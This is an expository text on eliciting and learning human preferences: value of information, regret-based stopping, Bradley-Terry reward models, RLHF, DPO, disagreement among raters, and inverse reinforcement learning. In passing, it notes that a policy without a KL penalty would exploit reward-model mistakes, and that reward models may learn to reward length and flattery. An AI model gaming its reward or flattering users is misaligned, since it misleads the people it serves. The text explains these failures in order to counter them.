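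Suppose every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the tenant makes no errors. B has the highest average utility, 0.60. If the designer asks "A or C?", the tenant says A with probability 0.52, and A's average utility among such tenants is 0.72. Otherwise the tenant says C, whose average utility is then 0.74. The overall average is 0.73, so asking the question raises average utility by 0.13. Knowing w exactly would raise it by 0.136, so this one question gets nearly all of the possible improvement.

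Each question in the prenatal study was a standard gamble with a set chance p. Although p could be any number between 0 and 1, Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable p is always one at which two courses of action tie. In a model with 108 outcomes, the system needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose stopping threshold, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss at the end was 0.01 to 0.04. With a stricter threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. These results come from replaying the utility functions of 51 women, and so few questions were enough partly because the new patients resembled the old ones.

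### Informative questions that change nothing

A designer might instead try to learn as much as possible about the utility function. Information gain is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty, where uncertainty is the entropy −Σ P(u)·log₂ P(u), in bits. If the user makes no errors, a yes/no question gains the most, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. The formula doesn't include the available options, so maximising information gain can lead to questions that are irrelevant to the decision.

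Suppose the designer estimates from past tenants that w is 0.2 with probability 0.10, and 0.7 or 0.9 with probability 0.45 each. Flat C is best for tenants with w = 0.2, and flat A is best for the rest. The designer could ask tenants to choose between B and C, and only those with w = 0.2 would choose C. Or the designer could ask them to choose between two imaginary flats, one scoring 1.0 on cheapness and 0 on closeness, and the other scoring 0.8 on both. The first has utility w and the second 0.8, so only tenants with w = 0.9 would choose the first.

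| Question | Chance of each answer | Information gain | Flat recommended after each answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | 90%, 10% | 0.47 bits | A, C | 0.044 |
| (1.0, 0) or (0.8, 0.8)? | 45%, 55% | 0.99 bits | A, A | 0 |

The question about imaginary flats gains twice as much information as "B or C?", but the designer will recommend A whatever the answer. "B or C?" usually gets the answer the designer expects, but one time in ten the answer changes the recommendation from A, worth 0.34 to the tenant, to C, worth 0.78.

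Information gain makes more sense if the utility function will be used again. Next month the landlord may have a flat at (0.8, 0.8), and then it would matter whether w is 0.7 or 0.9. Even for a single decision, splitting the possibilities evenly can work if the designer restricts which questions are allowed. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, choose the comparison that gives the most even split, but only compare options that are each best under some plausible set of weights. In their simulations, this took no more questions than choosing by value of information.

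### Looking more than one question ahead

The value of information, as defined above, assumes that the system will make its recommendation straight after the next answer, which can make the system stop asking questions too early. With the three equally likely weights used earlier (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), the question "A or B?" is worth 0.054 if the tenant answers with sensitivity β = 10. If β = 1, it is worth nothing, because B stays best after either answer. The system would therefore not ask it, even though asking it enough times would reveal what the tenant prefers.

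The problem can occur without any noise. In an example from *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, six outcomes form a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, but the system doesn't know which two the user loves. It can choose any neighbouring pair and give the user an even chance of each, or choose a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. Learning that the user loves one outcome leaves two possible pairs, and choosing either has an expected utility of about 0.73, still below the safe option. So no single question is worth asking, and a system that looks one step ahead recommends the safe option at once. Yet two or three correct answers would identify the pair, and choosing it is worth about 0.95.

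The paper's solution is to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions when something important, here the utility function, can be observed only through noisy signals. Computing a plan for a problem with just four outcomes took over three hours on a computer of the time, and the approximations sometimes led the program to ask nonsensical questions or get stuck in loops. Vayanos, McElfresh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization*, proved that finding the best set of questions under minimax regret is NP-hard even when there are only two items to recommend, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Most systems therefore still plan only one question ahead.

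### Kinds of question and the effort they take

Comparisons and gambles are the most common queries, but a system can use others:

| Query | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "B or C?" | Which of two utilities is higher |
| Bound | "A blue car for certain, or a 60% chance of red and otherwise grey?" | An upper or lower limit on one utility |
| Choice from a set | "Which of these three flats do you like best?" | One option's utility is at least as high as the others' |
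| Sorting | "Put these flats in order." | Every pairwise comparison at once |
| Rated comparison | "How much better is B than C?" | The approximate size of a difference |

Systems usually fill in fixed templates like these, although a language model can also write the questions. Users find some questions much harder than others. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities*, cite evidence that people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes. They therefore ask mostly about a few attributes at a time, holding related ones fixed. On a car rental problem, such questions cut the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 steps. Comparisons alone did less well overall but were very effective for the first ten or so questions, so a system can begin with these easier questions. To reduce regret to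 zero, the system also had to ask about complete cars.

Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* addresses a similar problem for plans made up of several decisions. Each plan amounts to a lottery with many possible outcomes, which makes two plans hard to compare, so they ask about one outcome at a time. Of the outcomes the plans could lead to, they choose the one whose utility is most uncertain.

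A question is also hard when the user is almost indifferent. In the prenatal study, the probability in each gamble was on average 0.21 away from the one at which the woman would have been indifferent, so most questions were fairly easy. A traditional interview closes in on this indifference point, so its last questions are the hardest.

Showing someone a shortlist is another way of asking a question, since their choice reveals something about their utility function. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) show that, under very general assumptions, the best set of options to recommend is also the most useful set to ask about. This addresses a possible tension described in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, which is that the best options to show might not be the most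 useful ones to ask about. With all values of w equally likely, a tenant who can pick from A and C gets 0.73 on average, compared with 0.67 from B and C and 0.66 from A and B. A and C are also the best pair to ask about, although B is the best flat to recommend alone.

If users make no errors, the best question and the best shortlist are equally valuable. Asking a user to pick from a shortlist is worth at least as much as the shortlist itself, because the system can then recommend whatever they picked. Conversely, for any question, the system can list the option it would recommend after each possible answer. A user who chooses from that list does at least as well as one who answers the question and gets the system's recommendation.

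### When to stop

A regret-based system stops when the worst-case regret falls below a tolerance set by the designer. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss over the remaining utility functions is small enough. The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the tenant has said that A is better than C, so w is at least 0.484. The worst-case regret of recommending A is then 0.06, which occurs if w is at the bottom of that range. But if all the remaining values are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.05, a regret-based system would ask another question, while a system that uses expected loss would stop.

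Boutilier and colleagues argue for minimizing worst-case regret because a method that does well on average can still give a particular user a bad recommendation. They report that clients using such software for procurement wanted a guarantee that they were not missing out on large savings. It can also be hard to find a trustworthy prior distribution over utility functions. However, minimax regret gives an improbable utility function as much influence as a likely one. It can also change its ranking of two options when a third becomes available, even if it does not recommend the third.

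A third rule is to ask the next question only if its value exceeds the burden of answering it. Both are measured in utility, so a burden of 0.02 means that answering is as bad for the user as losing 0.02 of utility. With that burden, the designer should ask "A or C?", which is worth 0.13, but should not follow the answer "A" with "A or B?", which is worth 0.005. Chajewska and colleagues suggest assigning a smaller burden to a second consecutive question about the same outcome, since the user already has that outcome in mind.

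For a series of decisions, Benabbou and Perny divide the total regret the user can accept across the decisions. If a plan involves at most four decisions and the user can accept a total regret of 0.20, the system keeps asking questions until the regret at each decision is at most 0.05.

### What a wrong answer does

Suppose a tenant whose w is 0.8 accidentally says that C is better than B. With β = 10, this happens about 4% of the time. The regret-based designer concludes that w is below 0.412, recommends C because its worst-case regret over that range is zero, and stops. The tenant gets a flat worth 0.27 to them when they could have had one worth 0.76.

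Boutilier and colleagues' strategies only ask questions that earlier answers have left open, so users never have an opportunity to contradict themselves. This saves effort, but it also means that nothing alerts the designer when a user gives a wrong answer. With less careful questioning, a wrong answer may leave no utility function that fits all the answers, which would show that there was a mistake.

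A Bayesian designer who initially considered the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally likely would also recommend C after the slip, but would still give w = 0.8 a probability of 3%. The expected loss from recommending C is 0.03, so a designer whose threshold is below 0.03 keeps asking questions. The most valuable next question is "A or C?". When the tenant correctly answers A, the designer recommends B. If the tenant then correctly chooses A over B, the designer recommends A.

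Escamocher and colleagues measured the difference with simulated users who answered 10% of questions wrongly. Each user had 1,000 options to choose from, scored on several criteria. Besides the two standard methods, they tested one that counts mistakes. It starts with 4,000 random sets of weights and counts how many of the user's answers each would make wrong. It keeps those within two mistakes of the best and stops when they all agree on the top option. The figures are for the version that splits the possibilities evenly:

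| Criteria | Regret-based: questions, success | Bayesian: questions, success | Mistake counting: questions, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6, 60% | 12.1, 97% | 11.6, 100% |
| 4 | 7.8, 34% | 17.9, 99% | 17.6, 99% |
| 5 | 11.9, 34% | 26.5, 97% | 25.8, 100% |
| 6 | 16.7, 28% | 35.9, 100% | 28.4, 100% |

Success here means finding the user's single best option, so a recommendation that was nearly as good counts as a failure. Even allowing for this strict measure, the regret-based method's short interviews look much less attractive once users make mistakes. Mistake counting needs no starting distribution, and a simpler version of it took 0.04 seconds to choose each question, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. Its success rate in a test with four criteria fell to 88% when users got a quarter of the answers wrong.

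Further questions could correct these simulated mistakes because the mistakes were independent, but they do not correct a bias such as the distortion of probabilities. The user who demanded a 65% chance of £3,600 before giving up £1,600 would turn down a 60% chance, and a regret-based system would then rule out the true utility of 0.5. A Bayesian system that assumes expected utility with random errors would shift its estimate in the same wrong direction, and its uncertainty would shrink each time it repeated the question.

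## Learning from comparisons between options

Interviews about flats and cars rely on a short list of attributes and a few well-chosen questions to one person. Neither suits a chatbot, because nobody can list everything that makes one reply better than another, and the developer needs scores for replies that don't exist yet. Developers therefore collect many thousands of comparisons, usually from many people (the raters), and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict which reply raters will prefer.

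### Fitting a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that learning from comparisons could work for complex behaviour. They applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. One network learned a reward that predicted their answers, while another learned to act to maximise that reward. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from comparisons alone. The system chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

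For language models, a rater sees a prompt x and two replies, and picks one. Call the preferred reply y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The reward model gives each a score r, and its loss on this comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Since σ is the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the rater's choice. Minimising the total loss finds the scores that make all the raters' choices, taken together, most probable.

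The flats show what one step of training does. Suppose the reward is a times cheapness plus b times closeness, and both weights start at 1. Flat A, at (0.9, 0.2), scores 1.1 and flat B, at (0.6, 0.6), scores 1.2, so the model gives "A over B" a probability of σ(−0.1) = 0.475. The tenant chooses A, and the loss is 0.744. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 1, each weight changes by

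(1 − 0.475) × (A's score on that attribute − B's score).

The weight on cheapness rises by 0.525 × 0.3 to 1.157, and the weight on closeness falls by 0.525 × 0.4 to 0.790. A now scores 1.200 and B 1.169, so their order has flipped, and the loss has fallen to 0.678. If the model had already predicted the choice with a probability of 0.99, the step would have been about fifty times smaller. A language model has billions of weights and takes text as input instead of two scores, but its weights are updated by the same rule.

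### Training a policy, with or without a reward model

The network that produces the replies is called the policy. In the standard procedure, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe it, developers first train the policy on good example replies, then fit a reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's average score. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, because otherwise the policy would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The quantity to maximise is

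average reward − κ × KL(π, π₀),

where π gives the new policy's probabilities, π₀ the starting policy's, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart they are. The best policy has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x).

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible replies, equally likely at the start, and one scores 1 higher than the other. With κ = 0.5, the best policy gives the higher-scoring reply e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time.

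*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = κ · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + κ · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts the policy's own probabilities into the loss:

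loss = −log σ(κ · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − κ · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

Suppose training has raised the preferred reply's probability from 2% to 3% and lowered the rejected reply's from 2% to 1%. With κ = 0.5, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55, which corresponds to a predicted 63% chance that a rater favours the preferred reply. DPO thus makes the same assumptions about raters as a reward model.

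DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning generates new replies and learns from the reward model's scores for them. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that DPO needs data covering every reply the policy might give, whereas reinforcement learning only needs data covering the replies of the best policy. This helps explain why reinforcement learning does better when the comparisons are not diverse, provided the reward model is right about replies it has not seen.

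Both methods were still in use in 2026. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same Bradley-Terry loss and penalty as the usual recipe. The reinforcement learning has changed more. Newer methods such as GRPO score a group of replies to the same prompt against each other, so they don't need an extra network to estimate how good a reply should be. DPO has many variants, some of which drop the starting policy from the formula. The raters can also be AI systems. The reward model in *VRM* is trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 annotations by GPT-4, so it learns GPT-4's estimate of what users want.

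A low loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove this in *Mind the Gap* for neural networks, which give nearly equal scores to nearly identical replies. If the scores can differ by at most 0.01, correcting a wrong order can lower the loss only from 0.698 to 0.688, so training does little to correct it. They require the preferred reply to score higher by a margin, which is larger for replies that differ more in meaning. In their tests, judges preferred the resulting model's replies in 58.5% of comparisons. Misordering two near-synonyms does little harm, but the error can matter when two replies look almost the same and only one contains a "not".

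### Four assumptions about raters

The Bradley-Terry loss is simple because of what it assumes about the people who supply the comparisons:

- One underlying score: every comparison involving a reply depends on a single number for that reply. For 1,000 replies to a prompt, the developer estimates 999 differences instead of 499,500 separate win rates. Reinforcement learning also gets a score for each reply on its own. Cyclic preferences are ruled out.
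- Choices that depend only on score differences: win rates can then be read as distances. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, each step is a difference of 1, and the model predicts 88% for A over C without anyone comparing them.
- Interchangeable raters: any rater can label any pair, so a developer can buy one label per pair from whoever is available and need not record who gave it.
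- Errors unrelated to content: mistakes then cancel out as the data grow. If raters favour long or flattering replies regardless of quality, the reward model learns to reward length and flattery.

Christiano and colleagues loosened the second assumption by supposing that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain logistic formula, a rater would choose a clip that scores 10 lower only once in about 22,000 comparisons. With random answers included, the rater would choose it at least once in twenty, so one mistaken answer no longer causes large changes in the model's scores.

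Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify when a set of scores can exactly reproduce the win rates in a comparison dataset. This is possible if and only if each reply can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of reply y beating reply y′ equal h(y)/h(y′). The odds must therefore multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. When the data fail this test, training finds the closest set of win rates that passes it, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. The scores then depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

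Data always pass the test if the preferred and rejected replies are drawn independently from two sources. The correct score for a reply is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A developer can arrange this by taking every preferred reply from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. But the reward model then learns to recognise the strong model's replies, so if the strong model opens with a greeting more often, the reward model will give greetings higher scores. Pukdee and colleagues also show that learning is faster when the true scores are far apart and the comparisons are well connected. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, there is no way to tell from the data how A compares with C.

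### Pooling raters who want different things

Suppose 60% of raters give reply X a utility of 1 and reply Y a utility of 0, while the other 40% give X 0 and Y 10. X's average utility is 0.6 and Y's is 4. If all raters pick the reply they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores X higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding a million raters would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but wouldn't change it.

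Noise can change the ranking of the two replies even when the utilities stay the same, because people make fewer errors when they care more. If these raters follow the logistic formula with a sensitivity of β = 1, the majority picks X only 73% of the time and the minority almost never picks it, so X wins 44% of comparisons and the reward model prefers Y. With β = 5, X wins about 60% again, and the reward model prefers X.

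Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the general problem as hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Here the hidden context is the rater's group. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled choices ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention it, and the few students who need the grant lose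 a great deal.

No other way of processing the same comparisons would solve this. If the 40% gave Y a utility of 0.1 instead of 10, and everyone still picked their preferred reply, every answer would be the same, but X would now have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.04. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such data. They also show that the Borda count gives the same order as the average if raters' departures from the average are independent and equally spread for every option, with some mild conditions on their distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the equal-spread condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other content.

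The average is a disputable target because it assumes that one rater's unit of utility is worth the same as another's, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that following the most extreme minority could be dangerous, so giving extreme preferences less weight can be a protection. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend the average by arguing that comparisons fix each group's utilities only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of one group's utilities would change no choices, but it could change the result of a rule such as "maximise the utility of the worst-off group". A weighted sum ranks the replies the same way whatever the constants are, and Shirali and colleagues see no reason to weight people unequally.

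With three or more options, the Borda count can favour something that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average. It beats each of the others 50.3% of the time when raters follow the logistic formula, and two thirds of the time when they make no errors. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see. In another example, raising one reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

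Raters may gain by lying. A rater whose favourite is in a close race with one rival can lower that rival's Borda count by voting against it in every comparison.

### Wins without sizes

Counting wins can also misorder options when there is no disagreement among raters, because a win by a hair counts the same as a rout. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, show this with three robot policies that earn between 0 and 1 on each task:

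| Policy | Scores | Average score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 on 30% of tasks, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Erratic | 1 on 70% of tasks, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Steady | 0.8 or 0.9, equally often | 0.85 | 50% |

The erratic policy beats the steady one on the 70% of tasks where it succeeds, but only by 0.1 or 0.2, and it loses the rest by 0.8 or 0.9. Its average score is therefore lower, yet a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first, and more data only increases the model's confidence in the wrong order. The win rates also violate the model's assumption that odds multiply. The erratic policy beats the steady one 70% of the time and the steady one beats the weak one 70% of the time, so the erratic policy should beat the weak one 84% of the time, but the actual rate is 70%. Badithela and colleagues recommend averaging the scores directly when they are available, as they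 are for robots. They accept that comparisons are often the best option for chatbots, because nobody can observe a reply's quality directly.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a similar point about a single developer choosing between language models. Raters will almost always prefer a corrected reply, whether the correction is to a spelling mistake or to dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model infers that the two corrections are equally valuable. Most datasets have only one comparison for each pair of replies, so they don't contain the win rates that Bradley-Terry needs to infer strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the best available model. This matters in practice because training improves some replies and makes others worse. In one DPO run, the loss on 27%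 of the test prompts was higher at the end than at the start.

Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such answers and said that adding the amount took only 6–10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. This shows that the amounts are not just noise, although training on amounts should be expected to help predict amounts. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a rater. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall.

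Ratings on a fixed scale also give some idea of how strong a preference is, but people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings agreed more closely.

### Telling disagreement from noise

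A developer who finds that raters split evenly between two replies might collect more labels, train separate models for different people, or conclude that the difference doesn't matter. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot show which response is appropriate. Three very different populations can produce the same even split:

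| Population | X wins | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Raters choosing "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between X and Y | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer X, half always prefer Y | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking raters to compare the same pair twice shows how much of the disagreement between them is lasting. If two different raters disagree about a pair 40% of the time, and one rater asked twice changes their answer 15% of the time, the remaining 25 percentage points come from stable differences between people. A "no preference" button separates the other two cases. The calculation assumes the second answer is a fresh judgement. A rater who remembers and repeats their first answer will look more decided than they are.

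Even comparisons of many different replies may not reveal the hidden groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers raters who each make one choice between two replies. Suppose half of them like long replies and the other half dislike them equally strongly. For any two replies, each wins 50% of the time, exactly as if nobody cared about length, so adding more raters cannot distinguish the two cases.

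Offering three replies can distinguish raters who disagree about length from raters who don't care about it. Suppose the utilities of a short, a medium and a long reply are 0, 2 and 4 for half the raters and 0, −2 and −4 for the rest. Under the logistic formula, 44% of the pooled raters choose the short reply, 12% the medium and 44% the long. If nobody cared about length, each reply would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that asking each rater to choose once among three replies is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited raters and enough variety in the replies. The theorem assumes logistic errors and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, whereas Saravanan and colleagues' repeated questions require neither assumption.

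When the developer knows which choices came from the same rater, EM-DPO can train a separate policy for each group of raters without knowing the groups in advance. It starts with several copies of the policy, then repeatedly estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each copy's group and trains each copy mostly on the raters who seem to fit it. If the system can't tell which group a new user belongs to, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies into one policy that limits the largest regret of any group. Adding a constant to a group's utilities does not change its regret, so it does not affect this rule, though it can affect a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off group.

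Siththaranjan and colleagues use ordinary comparisons but have the reward model predict a range of utilities for each reply. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The reward model had no information about which criterion each rater used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

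Shirali and colleagues note that separate reward models for different users require more resources to train and store. They also argue that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

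## Inferring utility from what people do

Asking people to compare options takes their time, but they already reveal preferences through what they buy, where they live and how they travel to work. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices "revealed preferences". Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It starts with a person's behaviour and a model of their situation, and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

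Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function from behaviour. One is to make a machine copy an expert, for which any reward function that produces the right behaviour will do. The other is to learn what the person wants, which requires the correct reward function and is much harder.

### From actions to a reward function

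The usual model of the situation is a Markov decision process. It lists the states the person can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step the person has to wait. The value of an action includes what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state, if the person acts as well as possible from then on.

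Suppose a tenant with w = 0.8 can rent flat B today, for a utility of 0.60, or spend the day viewing flat A and rent it tomorrow, for a utility of 0.76. The viewing is unpleasant, with a reward of −0.05. With γ = 0.9, going to the viewing has a Q of −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.63, so it is the better choice. An observer who assumed that the tenant cared only about that day's reward would wrongly conclude that the tenant enjoys viewings.

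As with comparisons, most methods allow for noise. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person with reward function R takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), summing over the available actions a′.

With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q in place of utility, and β is again the sensitivity, which this literature calls the rationality parameter. Bayes' rule applies as before, with one factor for each observed action:

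P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

When a tenant makes a single choice among the three flats, Q is just the utility of each flat. Suppose the tenant rents B while all three are available, and the designer starts with three equally likely weights and assumes β = 10:

| w | Best flat | Chance of renting B | Belief after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | C | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.48 | 0.61 |
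| 0.8 | A | 0.17 | 0.21 |

With β = 1, each belief would stay within 0.01 of a third.

Two other response models are common. One assumes that people always act optimally. The other, maximum causal entropy, assumes that they maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Even if the tenant never makes a mistake, renting B is consistent with every w between 0.41 and 0.57. It is also consistent with a reward function that assigns zero to everything, since every choice is then optimal. Longer sequences of actions add more ambiguity. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 90 now followed by a penalty of 100 at the next step comes to 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Adding such a pair to the reward function doesn't change what the person does, so observing them can't show whether the pair belongs there.

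Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scaling, by offsetting rewards like the 90 and the 100, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. These differences do no harm as long as the situation stays the same, because both functions rank the same behaviour as better.

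The uncertainty about w is different because it affects what the tenant would choose in other situations, so the designer can reduce it by watching more choices. For example, if a flat becomes available that scores 0.7 on cheapness and 0.5 on closeness, the tenant will leave B for it only if w is above 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that watching a person who chooses optimally in enough different situations can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but they argue that more watching does not help when the person may not choose optimally.

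### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function could have produced it when paired with some planner. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

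Suppose a tenant always takes B if it is available, takes A if B has gone, and takes C only if nothing else is left. Three accounts fit equally well:

| Account | Utilities of A, B and C | How the tenant chooses | Best flat for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of B | 0.5, 1, 0 | Takes the best flat available | B |
| Perverse hater of B | −0.5, −1, 0 | Takes the worst flat available | C |
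| Creature of habit | 0, 0, 0 | Works down a fixed list: B, A, C | Any |

The accounts predict the same choice from every set of flats, so each observation multiplies the probabilities of all three by the same number, and Bayes' rule leaves their proportions unchanged. A designer who gave the perverse hater a probability of 1% at first will still give it 1% after a thousand choices. Yet the accounts disagree about which flat to recommend. If the designer has no basis for favouring one reward function over another, then whatever an assistant does, it risks at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

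Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The argument has two steps:

- Any account of the tenant contains all the information needed to predict the tenant's behaviour. A program for the behaviour alone therefore needs to be at most slightly longer than the shortest account.
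- A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of three odd accounts. One gives everything zero reward and has the person follow the program regardless. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program outputs, and has the person take the most rewarding action. The last puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner.

So these odd accounts are always among the simplest available. Adding minus signs to a sensible account also makes it only slightly more complex, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

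Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, because it must describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of these shoppers has to specify the size of the effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. These observations support the conjecture but do not prove it. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character.

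People don't conclude that a tenant who rents B year after year hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others want and how they choose, which people did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some of them too.

### Assumptions about how people choose

The Boltzmann-rational model is one such assumption. Because β is positive, the person takes better actions more often, which rules out the perverse hater, who tends to choose what he hates. But a designer who uses the model will wrongly infer that someone who chooses B out of habit loves B. If the tenant renews the lease ten times out of inertia and the designer treats each renewal as a fresh choice among the three flats with β = 10, the designer's probability that w is 0.5 rises above 99.99%.

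A more accurate model can allow for a known bias. Most methods assume that people discount the future by the same proportion at every step. Someone who takes £100 today over £110 tomorrow should then take £100 in 30 days over £110 in 31 days, but many people would wait the extra day in the second case. Hyperbolic discounting fits both choices by dividing the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. With k = 0.2, tomorrow's £110 is worth about £92 today, so the person prefers £100 now. At 30 and 31 days, the values are £14.29 and £15.28, so the person prefers the £110.

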